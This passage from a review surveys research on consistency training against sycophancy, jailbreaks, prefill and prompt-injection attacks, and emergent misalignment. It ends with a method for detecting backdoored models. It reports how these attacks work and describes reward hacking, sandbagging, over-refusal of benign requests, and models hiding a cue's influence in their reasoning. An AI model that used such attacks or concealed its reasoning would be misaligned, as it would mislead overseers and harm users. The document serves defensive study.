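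BCT did better in all ten comparisons. ACT stopped most of the ClearHarm attacks on the Gemma 2 models but fewer than a third on the Gemma 3 models and Gemini. Irpan and colleagues don't explain this difference.

A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. They therefore tested harmless requests that look harmful, and on Gemini they also tried both losses together. These are averages over two test sets for each measure:

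| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped most attacks but also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this to how they chose the final run, since some BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer needless refusals. They had trouble reaching BCT's level of safety with ACT at any setting they tried. The figures for harmless requests are less certain because the two sets contain only 191 requests in total, and the set-up included no examples of harmless requests to discourage over-refusal. On all four Gemma models, ACT stayed within about two points of the untrained model's average on the two sets.

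Training with BCT and ACT together gave almost the same result as BCT alone. ACT used a loss weight of only 0.0001, because even small activation gradients could greatly change the model's behaviour. The researchers suspect that BCT's gradient was much larger than ACT's, so the experiment doesn't rule out that balancing the two better would help.

The two methods also produced different kinds of refusal. Gemini tended to refuse directly after BCT, while after ACT it gave longer explanations and more often played its assigned role without supplying the harmful information. BCT may make the model's responses less varied because it trains on particular refusals.

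### Each loss leaves the other error high

To test whether the two losses change a model in the same way, Irpan and colleagues measured both while training Gemma 3 4B to avoid sycophancy. ACT brought the activations on the shared prompt tokens closer together, as intended, but barely reduced the cross-entropy on the clean answers. BCT reduced the cross-entropy, but the activations moved further apart. Even so, the two methods had almost the same effect on sycophancy, with 73.3% of answers avoiding it after ACT and 74.0% after BCT.

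BCT's result is a practical example of similar outputs with different activations. Its loss covers only the response, so the prompt's activations can change freely as long as the response is correct. A developer who judged this run by its activation-matching error would have thought it was failing.

ACT's curve is harder to interpret because the cross-entropy is an average over the tokens of a sampled answer, many of which probably don't depend on the cue. The model could therefore stop choosing the suggested option without changing the average much.

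ACT was at best slightly better than BCT and at worst less effective, although it tended to have fewer side effects. Irpan and colleagues had expected either that training consistent activations would prove too difficult or that ACT would clearly beat BCT because it constrains the model's computation more directly, and they write that both expectations were wrong. In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall. It is also easier to implement because it needs no access to activations.

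### ACT on reasoning models

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ACT. They trained five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Under BCT, such a model has to learn to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer, which can take thousands of tokens, while ACT's target stays the same size however long the response is. The jailbreaks reworded the whole request, so the clean and wrapped prompts shared only about six tokens, which end the user's turn and open the model's.

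They tested the models on fixed jailbreaks and on an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request and succeeded if any attempt worked. Against undefended models, it succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests.

| Model | Fixed attacks: untrained | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks: ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
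| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 15% |

On fixed attacks, the remaining success rate was lower with BCT than with ACT on two of the five models, although the paper describes ACT's rate as uniformly lower. ACT had a clear advantage only on the two Qwen models. Against the adaptive attacker, ACT did better on four models and tied on the fifth. That attacker didn't always find the strongest attack, since it succeeded less often than the fixed jailbreaks against Qwen3-1.7B trained with BCT.

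ACT's side effects were larger this time, lowering accuracy on MMLU by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for BCT. Shah and colleagues used MMLU to measure the usefulness of the jailbreak-trained models. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model also refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and ACT had done better than BCT on such requests in the DeepMind study.

They also tested prompt injection, in which text supplied as data contains an instruction meant to override the user's. On three of the models, most fixed attacks failed after either kind of training. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better on all three benchmarks. On one of them, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. But the adaptive attacker succeeded more often against BCT on this model, at 57.4% compared with 37.0% for ACT. Neither method protected Gemma, where the adaptive attacker succeeded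 more than 95% of the time. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was slightly more robust, but the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.

Two further experiments suggest how ACT protects reasoning models from jailbreaks. In the first, Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had concluded it should comply. Every model trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, as judged by a simple heuristic, while most models trained with BCT lost much of their resistance. BCT had taught them to give a safe answer after safe reasoning, but its training data contained no refusals after harmful reasoning.

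In the second, the researchers averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens, which gave them a direction. When they added a large multiple of this direction to the original Qwen3-8B's activations, the model refused every jailbreak. Subtracting it from the ACT model's activations cut refusals from about 95% to 1%. Adding and subtracting both worked only on the two Qwen models, and adding the direction also made the original Qwen3-8B refuse 21% of harmless requests. ACT may therefore have taught, at least in part, a general tendency to refuse that doesn't depend on reconstructing the clean request. The training data would allow this, because the clean prompts behind the jailbreaks were all harmful requests.

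### Differences between the two studies

The most obvious difference between the studies is the models they used. Irpan and colleagues tested chat models and turned off Gemini's reasoning, so a model trained with BCT had much less text to reproduce. The later study's models produced long reasoning, which made BCT harder and left the trained model open to attacks on the reasoning itself.

The later study also used far less jailbreak data, about 100 pairs per model, which may have hurt BCT. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to reduce sycophancy significantly in its experiments. Shah and colleagues trained both methods on 100 ordinary instructions as well, with a loss term that kept the model's behaviour on them close to the original model's. The DeepMind study had no such term.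 Shah and colleagues also adjusted the size of ACT's LoRA correction for each model but used the same BCT recipe for all of them.

The tests also measured different things. Irpan and colleagues trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on two others, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the responses. The later study took its training and test requests from the same collection and judged responses with a classifier finetuned to score harmful compliance. The two judges could score a response differently if it goes along with the request but withholds the dangerous part. Counting success in any of 40 attempts is also a stricter test than averaging the success rate of prepared attacks.

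Some forms of output matching resist adaptive attacks better than BCT, so BCT's weakness against them doesn't show that matching activations is necessary. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) has the trained model answer the wrapped prompt, then compares its token probabilities with those of the original model given the clean prompt. Unlike BCT, this method trains the model on its own current responses. Han and colleagues report that about 99% of held-out requests withstood an adaptive attacker, and that ordinary BCT did worse. Two of their three models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, also appear in the ACT study, where the attacker succeeded on 0% and 1% of requests. They did not train an ACT model for comparison, but their result suggests that output matching can be about as robust as ACT when the model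 trains on its own responses.

### Cues in new places and cues that are correct

More recently, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared ACT and BCT using identical sycophancy data for both and repeated each training run with three random seeds. It also included two other methods, one of which matches attention patterns, an internal target introduced in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). The main measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly without a cue but switches to the cue's wrong answer when the cue is present. Only questions answered correctly without a cue are counted, so factual errors can't inflate the measure.

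| Model | Trained cue: untrained | ACT | BCT | New kinds of cue: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.0% | 24.1% | 11.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 23.6% | 35.0% | 42.1% | 32.6% | 42.1% |

BCT did better on Gemma and ACT did better on Llama. Gupta and colleagues also finetuned Gemma on the same answers without any cue in the prompts. This produced two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue, so much of BCT's benefit there came from training the model on its own answers.

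Every training cue came before the question, which gave ACT the longest possible suffix. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the cue-following on either model. On Llama, for cues that were about equally strong before training, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Tokens attend only to earlier ones, so ACT may mainly have trained the model not to carry information from a cue into the question tokens that follow it. That doesn't help when the response tokens attend to the cue directly.

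BCT's effect also depended on the cue's position, and it made Llama more sycophantic when the cue was at the end of the prompt. Training with cues in four different positions made BCT work on both models when the cue was at the end. A low matching error on prompts with the cue at the front would not have shown these effects.

Gupta and colleagues then used patching to find what training had changed inside the models. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. Training had therefore weakened the cues' influence without removing this pathway. For ACT, most of the change was in the layers before these heads.

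Users' suggestions are sometimes right. Before training, on questions that the models got wrong without help, they followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Both objectives make this likely because the clean prompt contains no suggestion, so a model that perfectly matched its behaviour on that prompt would ignore correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so part of the improvement they measured may come from the models becoming generally less likely to use what the user says.

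The model's behaviour on clean prompts also has to be good. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed jailbreak examples where the model did not refuse the clean request. Gupta and colleagues cite work by David Africa and Arathi Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, with a statistically significant effect for ACT.

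Imran and colleagues found that when a cue still changed a BCT-trained model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the cue less often than before training. BCT's target answers never mention a cue, because the original model wrote them without seeing one. This would be harmless if training removed the cue's influence completely, but when some influence remains, someone reading the reasoning is less likely to notice it. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT also affects whether a model mentions the cue, but they tested only BCT.

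## The same comparison on six kinds of misbehaviour

Sycophancy and jailbreaks both involve a misleading cue in the prompt, but other failures take different forms. A model may answer a harmful request because someone else has written the first words of its response, or its answers may get worse after a user has rejected many of them. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues compared output and activation matching on sycophancy, jailbreaks and four other problems. They also introduced two internal targets besides the residual stream that ACT matches.

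### Matching feed-forward states and attention patterns

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which many papers call MLPs. In the models they used, a feed-forward block first turns its input $x$ into a longer vector

$$m(x)=\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero. Another matrix then converts $m$ back to the width of the residual stream. The loss is the average cosine distance between these vectors on the wrapped and clean prompts, over all layers and the $n$ tokens that the prompts share:

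$$L_{\text{MLPCT}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\Bigl(1-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(m^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}}),\,m^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(p_{\text{clean}})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Training changes only the attention matrices and leaves the feed-forward weights frozen, so the model has to learn to pass similar inputs to the feed-forward blocks whether or not the cue is present.

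Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights themselves. At each shared token, each of the $J$ heads in a layer spreads a total weight of one over the current and earlier positions. AttCT compares these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$L_{\text{AttCT}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|\,J\,n}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{JSD}\bigl(A^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,j,t}(p_{\text{clean}}),\,A^{\theta}_{\ell,j,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}})\bigr).$$

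Zero error guarantees less for MLPCT and AttCT than for ACT. MLPCT uses cosine distance, which ignores vector length, so its error can be zero even if the feed-forward blocks add vectors of different lengths with and without the cue. With AttCT, even if every head gives the cue no weight and gives the shared tokens their clean weights, the heads can still move different information because AttCT also trains the value matrices. If the value and output matrices were unchanged, those attention weights would give the shared tokens their clean activations at every layer.

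The choice of distance made a large difference for MLPCT. On Gemma 3 4B, a suggested wrong answer initially raised the model's chance of giving that answer by 0.53. Training with cosine distance reduced the rise to 0.07, and training with squared error reduced it to 0.16. Normalising the vectors before taking the squared error reduced it only to 0.36, probably because averaging over thousands of coordinates made the loss too small to train well under the same settings. Gautam and colleagues attribute the weaker result to lost information about magnitudes, but cosine distance ignores magnitudes too. For unit vectors, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2(1-\cos(u,v))$, so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. A poorly scaled loss can therefore make a target look much worse than it is.

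### Which methods the researchers tested

| Problem | What triggers the misbehaviour | Methods | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer | BCT, ACT, MLPCT, AttCT | Five, from 4 to 27 billion parameters |
| Jailbreaks | Other text surrounds a harmful request | BCT, MLPCT, AttCT | The same five |
| Prefill attacks | An attacker writes the start of the response | BCT, ACT, AttCT, BCT with MLPCT | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B |
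| Repeated rejection | The user rejects answer after answer | BCT, ACT, MLPCT, AttCT | Gemma 3 27B |
| Adopted personas | Facts about a person precede a question | BCT, ACT, MLPCT, AttCT | One 27-billion-parameter Gemma |
| Conditional misalignment | A system prompt from earlier training returns | BCT | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B |

The paper's summary of results also includes jailbreak figures for ACT, but they are identical to BCT's, and according to the detailed results, the team did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks.

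### Internal targets did best on sycophancy

The first two rows below show how much of the cue's original effect remained after training, averaged over the five models. The third shows how often the models agreed with users' views on topics such as politics and philosophy. A model with no sycophancy would score 50%, and the untrained models averaged 90%.

| | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
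| Cue effect remaining, held-out set | 78% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Cue effect remaining, MMLU | 95% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Agreement with users' views | 79% | 80% | 84% | 84% |

ACT and AttCT almost removed the effect of suggested answers in multiple-choice questions but left most of the excess agreement with users' opinions. BCT's lower average on opinions comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B, which fell to 46%. The other four models stayed between 83% and 93%.

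Irpan and colleagues had found ACT and BCT about equally effective against sycophancy, but in this study BCT had almost no effect on some models. On Gemma 3 4B, the cue effect on MMLU was 0.520 before BCT and 0.524 after it. BCT had clearly reduced the same model's sycophancy in the DeepMind experiments. The training recipe is the most likely reason for the difference. The results are good evidence that internal targets work on this type of cue, but weak evidence that they work better than well-tuned BCT.

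BCT was also ineffective against jailbreaks. On Gemma 3 27B, ClearHarm attacks succeeded 49% of the time before BCT and 51% after it. The DeepMind team's BCT had stopped most of these attacks on the same model, but it used several times as many training examples as this study, which had only 65 to 175 suitable requests per model. AttCT roughly halved the attack success rate on both Gemma models, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

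### Why internal losses vanish on prefill attacks

In a prefill attack, the attacker submits a harmful request and writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Sure, here is how to", which the model then continues. The clean text is the request up to the marker that opens the model's turn. The wrapped text is the same tokens followed by the attacker's words.

Let the clean text have $L$ tokens. The two texts have the same tokens up to position $L$, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the original model has the same activations and attention weights on both texts up to that point. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT compare only these positions, so all three losses start at zero. They can't go lower, so their gradients are also zero and they don't change the model. The supplied words affect the model's computation only after position $L$, where the clean text has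 no tokens to compare.

The paper's appendix on prefill attacks gives the same explanation and notes that the attention matrices over the shared tokens are identical bit for bit. ACT had also done badly on cues at the end of a prompt, which are a milder case because a few shared tokens still follow them. The table shows how much the supplied words raised the compliance rate on 50 harmful requests.

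| Model | Untrained | ACT | AttCT | BCT | BCT with MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 50% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 80% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

A loss with no gradient should leave the model unchanged, which fits AttCT's result on Gemma but not ACT's rise to 80%. Llama's accuracy on general questions also fell from 59.4% to 50.6% after ACT. Rounding errors or another part of the training may have changed the weights, but the paper does not explain these results.

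The BCT used here differed from the usual version. The researchers trained the model to give, after every supplied word, the same probabilities that the original model gave for the first token of its response. This teaches the model to start its response afresh at any point, for example with a refusal. They also added a small loss on examples of refusals, so the matching loss may not be the only thing that removed the effect.

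### Repeated rejection by the user

Gemma models sometimes write increasingly despairing responses when a user keeps rejecting their answers. To test this, Gautam and colleagues had a user send neutral rejections for 20 turns. A judge model scored the distress in each response from 0 to 10, and a response counts as highly distressed if it scores 5 or more. In a separate test, the system prompt also gave the model a command it could use to delete itself. The table includes a control trained on ordinary instructions.

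| Gemma 3 27B | Untrained | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly distressed at turn 20, general requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Highly distressed at turn 20, puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% | 94.7% |
| Average distress score, puzzles | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |
| Used the deletion command, general requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 45% | 37% | 32% |
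| Used the deletion command, puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% | 39% | 43% | 36% |

BCT brought distress near zero, while all three internal methods raised the average score. With the internal methods, the rate of self-deletion was lower than the untrained model's in five of the six cases, although the paper's text says it was equal or higher.

Token order again explains part of the failure. The user's request comes before the rejections, so its activations don't depend on them, and a loss on the request alone starts at zero. The researchers therefore extended the matching to the latest response and rejection, a median of 612 tokens. The clean text contained only the request, so most of those tokens had no clean counterpart. Gautam and colleagues argue that many internal states could then satisfy the loss without producing calm responses. They also suggest that distress depends on a few directions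 in the residual stream, and that a loss over every coordinate gives those directions little weight.

BCT had an advantage in its data, because it trained on 1,868 calm responses, some of which a Gemini model had adjusted for tone. The internal methods had no calm response to match. A fairer comparison could follow IA2, the method for copying the effect of examples in a prompt. Both models would read the same calm response, one after the plain request and the other after the rejections, and training would match their activations on the response's tokens. The same approach would give an internal loss something to match in prefill attacks. The experiments show that matching the prompt's activations fails on these problems, but they do not show whether matching the response's activations would also fail.

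The calmness that BCT trained into the model had side effects. Misleading arguments for a wrong answer influenced the model 14.4 percentage points more often. The average alignment score of its answers fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100 when facts about a notorious person followed the question, but rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came first. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate under pressure, even when it should have objected.

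### Adopted personas

A list of harmless facts about someone's birthplace, diet and hobbies can lead a model to answer as that person. The researchers tested this with 24 harmful and 20 benign figures. All four methods trained on facts about Hitler only, with the model's own answers to the bare questions as the reference. A judge then checked whether the model had adopted the identity and scored its answers for alignment. These are the averages with 32 facts in the prompt:

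| | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a harmful persona | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Alignment score, harmful personas | 11 | 100 | 69 | 49 | 100 |
| Adopted a benign persona | 97% | 0% | 49% | 52% | 0% |
| Alignment score, benign personas | 90 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 60 |

MLPCT removed the personas but lowered the score on benign ones from 90 to 60. The paper interprets this drop as the model losing its ability to engage with harmless biographical facts. However, MLPCT scored exactly 60 for each of the 20 benign figures, which suggests a stock answer or a quirk of the scoring. BCT scored better, but it also stopped the model from adopting any benign persona, so a user who wanted to interview Marie Curie could not do so. Training with BCT on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same results, so the model had apparently learned to ignore personas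 in general.

Gautam and colleagues recommend internal targets when every token of the wrapped prompt has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the misbehaviour develops over the whole response. The persona results fit this rule poorly, because BCT did best even though the question followed the facts in both training and testing, so the internal losses could be applied to shared tokens.

### A system prompt that brings misbehaviour back

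Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as dangerous sports advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting reduces it by adding a system prompt during finetuning that describes the bad behaviour, so the model learns to associate the two. The misbehaviour largely disappears when the prompt is absent. When Gautam and colleagues put the prompt back for models trained on sports advice, 29% to 40% of answers were misaligned.

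They then applied BCT. The model answered 200 questions without the system prompt and learned to give the same answers with it. This cut misaligned answers under the restored prompt by 96% to 100%, while further training on ordinary instructions achieved only part of that reduction. BCT also worked for paraphrases of the prompt, but 11% to 17% of answers were still misaligned under a generic prompt asking for malicious behaviour. The figure for the original models under that prompt was about 60%, according to Gautam and Shah's reply to a reader of their companion post. The experiment didn't include an internal method, so it can't show whether the choice of target matters for this problem.

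### Transfer from one problem to another

Training against one problem sometimes changed a model's behaviour on others. Gemma 3 27B's average distress score on puzzles rose from 4.50 to 5.91 after MLPCT training against sycophancy. MLPCT training against distress raised it almost as much, to 5.87, so the increase may have little to do with the training data.

The paper's main text reports that BCT training against distress raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87, because the model had learned to stay engaged when it should have refused. The appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would make the change a large improvement. The appendix is probably right, because it reports refusal rates for all six versions of the model and discusses BCT's 38-point gain as an increase in safety. The introduction also says that the internal methods reduced refusals, which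 fits the appendix's figures.

BCT against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by 58% and the distress score from 4.50 to 0.81. The paper attributes such transfer to the model learning to resist confident but misleading context. But this model did not get better at resisting ClearHarm jailbreaks, so a more general effect of the finetuning may be responsible.

Another reported gain may not be real. After MLPCT training against sycophancy, the effect of prefill attacks fell from 0.52 to 0.34. But in the paper's main prefill test, 0.52 is the baseline for Llama, and Gemma's is 0.36. If the authors used Llama's baseline for Gemma by mistake, the effect fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

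### The direction of change inside the model

The three internal methods have different targets but appear to change a model in similar ways. Training Gemma 3 4B on any one of the internal losses also reduced the other two, while BCT reduced mainly its own loss. To compare the changes directly, the researchers recorded activations at the last prompt token on 300 questions with suggested wrong answers. For each method, they averaged the difference between the trained and original model,

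$$\Delta=\mathbb E_x\bigl[h^{\text{trained}}(x)-h^{\text{original}}(x)\bigr].$$

At layer 13, the internal methods' directions had an average cosine similarity with one another of about 0.75 in the attention outputs and 0.79 in the feed-forward outputs. Unrelated directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional space typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. BCT's direction had a similarity near zero with the others at layer 13, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at the feed-forward output of layer 28.

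The researchers also copied the ACT model's residual stream at layer 26 into the original model, at the last prompt token. They tested only questions where the original model had chosen the suggested wrong answer and the trained model was correct, and the original model now answered 78% of them correctly. This shows that most of the correction was present in one vector by layer 26, but it doesn't show where the correction arose, because the stream at a late layer contains the results of every earlier layer. If the two models shared an unembedding, copying the stream at the last layer would recover nearly all of the correction.

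In another test, cancelling the change in the residual stream at a later layer removed the effect of all four methods' directions. This result was almost inevitable because layers communicate only through the stream, though the paper presents it as evidence that the stream carries the correction.

BCT's separate direction is also hard to interpret, because these experiments used Gemma 3 4B, where BCT had failed to reduce sycophancy. Perhaps output matching corrects sycophancy along a different direction, or perhaps all successful methods share a direction and BCT's differed because it failed. Repeating the analysis with a BCT model that resists the cues would distinguish these explanations. Gautam and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism or show that the pattern holds for other problems and model families. They also trained every model with LoRA,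 so full finetuning may behave differently.

### When the reference model already misbehaves

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction $c$ of clean prompts and $w$ of wrapped ones. Perfect consistency changes the rate on wrapped prompts from $w$ to $c$, which is an improvement only if $c < w$.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already misbehave. They finetuned open models to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT. The faults were sycophancy, emergent misalignment, reward hacking (satisfying the test for a task without doing the task), and reliance on spurious correlations (such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance). Each entry below covers 20 runs.

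| Fault | Change in misbehaviour: ACT | BCT | Runs that improved: ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points | 100% | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points | 95% | 95% |
| Spurious correlations | +9.5 points | −13.2 points | 30% | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points | 10% | 35% |

The results for reward hacking and emergent misalignment were statistically significant for both methods, as was ACT's increase in sycophancy. The other three results were not. According to the paper's appendix, its version of BCT matched token probabilities on the tokens that both prompts end with, the same positions ACT uses. The main text instead describes ordinary BCT on sampled responses. If the appendix is right, the two methods differed mainly in what they matched, and this made little difference for two of the four faults.

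Africa and Mani say sycophancy rose because their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues had started with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani also suggest that consistency training tends to strengthen stable habits and weaken erratic ones. As evidence, they gave the same prompts to an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The KL divergence between the two models' responses was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

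In a separate comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which had not been trained as assistants. It left sycophancy almost unchanged in instruction-tuned models, so the danger may be smaller for an ordinary chatbot. However, all the faults were artificial, and language models judged many of the results.

### Matching the rate of a behaviour

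BCT-trained models mentioned a cue less often, even when it had changed their answer. Imran and colleagues also checked whether ordinary finetuning could explain this, by training control models on pairs in which both prompts were clean. These models still mentioned cues about as often as before, so the decline came from training on pairs in which only one prompt had a cue.

Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to match only how often a behaviour occurs. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let $p$ be the share that follow the cue's suggestion when the cue is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that give the same answer without it. A response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

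$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is 0.40 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.05, a response that follows the cue receives −0.21 and any other receives +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on the wording or the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue without a penalty.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one type of cue and tested them on that type and five others. On the trained type, BCT reduced cue-following more than rate matching did. On the new types, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS, only rate matching significantly reduced cue-following on average, because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its previous turn. After rate matching, neither model mentioned any new type of cue significantly less often, but GPT-OSS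 did mention the trained type less often. Rate matching needed 16,384 sampled responses, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT.

Some of the apparent concealment under BCT could be chance. The test used one response with the cue and one without, so a model can switch to the suggested answer through random sampling. As training weakens the cue, these chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and there is less reason to mention the cue in them. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because with Llama, rate matching reduced switching on new cues as much as BCT did, without a similar fall in mentions.

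With ACT, the model can still attend to the cue and mention it while responding. But if training removes information about the cue from the shared tokens, the model could mention the cue less often even when it still affects the answer.

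## Copying a model that hides a behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a fixed string or a kind of request. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), it is a nine-token Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. Two related problems are sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability on an evaluation, and censorship that affects only certain topics.

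A developer who copies such a model on ordinary prompts may never show the copy a trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use this gap to look for hidden behaviours. They train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then search for other prompts on which the two models still differ. This can work only if a close match on ordinary prompts leaves the hidden behaviour behind, so the results are also evidence about what activation matching guarantees. (They call the trained model the reference. Here it is the copy, and the suspect supplies the target.)

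### Training the copy and scoring prompts

The copy starts as a public model that the researchers assume to be clean, usually from the same family as the suspect. Training lowers the squared distance between the copy's activations and the suspect's, summed over all layers and averaged over about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Haselhorst and colleagues refined this loss by dividing each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. They also matched every token position, not only the last one.

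After training, they scored new prompts at the final prompt token, just before the model begins its response. One score adds up the Euclidean distances between the two models' activations over all layers, and the other adds up the cosine distances:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_\ell\left\lVert h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x)-h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\right\rVert,\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_\ell\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x),h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

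The test set is the same for every suspect. It has 518 groups of ten prompts, and each group has one theme. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote the prompts from instructions that didn't mention any backdoor. But the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so an auditor who knew nothing about a suspect might not have had those groups.

The z-score measures how many standard deviations a group's average score $\bar s(G)$ lies above the average for harmless prompts:

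$$z(G)=\frac{\bar s(G)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The paper's threshold is 1.645, which 5% of values from a standard normal distribution exceed. About 26 of the 518 groups would pass it by chance, so a score slightly above the threshold is weak evidence.

### The Harry Potter backdoor

For their main example, Haselhorst and colleagues finetuned all the weights of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. About 90% of the training data was ordinary instructions. Another 5% were triggers, messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, each answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The last 5% were near-misses, similar messages with normal responses. When tested, the suspect model produced a quotation for every trigger and for none of the near-misses.

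The table shows the z-scores based on cosine distance. The average distance over the 518 groups was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The last two columns show each z-score converted to a distance and an approximate angle, assuming that this mean and standard deviation also apply to the trigger prompts.

| Prompts | Hidden behaviour | z-score | Cosine distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
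| Average of all groups | No | 0 | 0.0017 | 3° |
| Obsession with a fictional franchise | No | 2.74 | 0.0027 | 4° |
| Harry Potter as a topic | No | 6.06 | 0.0040 | 5° |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Yes | 204.26 | 0.080 | 23° |

The copy's activations point in almost the same direction as the suspect's on ordinary prompts, but the cosine distance between them is nearly 50 times as large on the trigger. An average over ordinary prompts would not have revealed this difference, because averages can obscure the effect of a rare input.

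On the topic group, the activations differ more than usual even though the suspect doesn't produce a quotation. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being selective. To respond normally to a near-miss, the suspect must distinguish it from a real trigger, which the copy never learned to do. An auditor can therefore find clues to a trigger without guessing it exactly.

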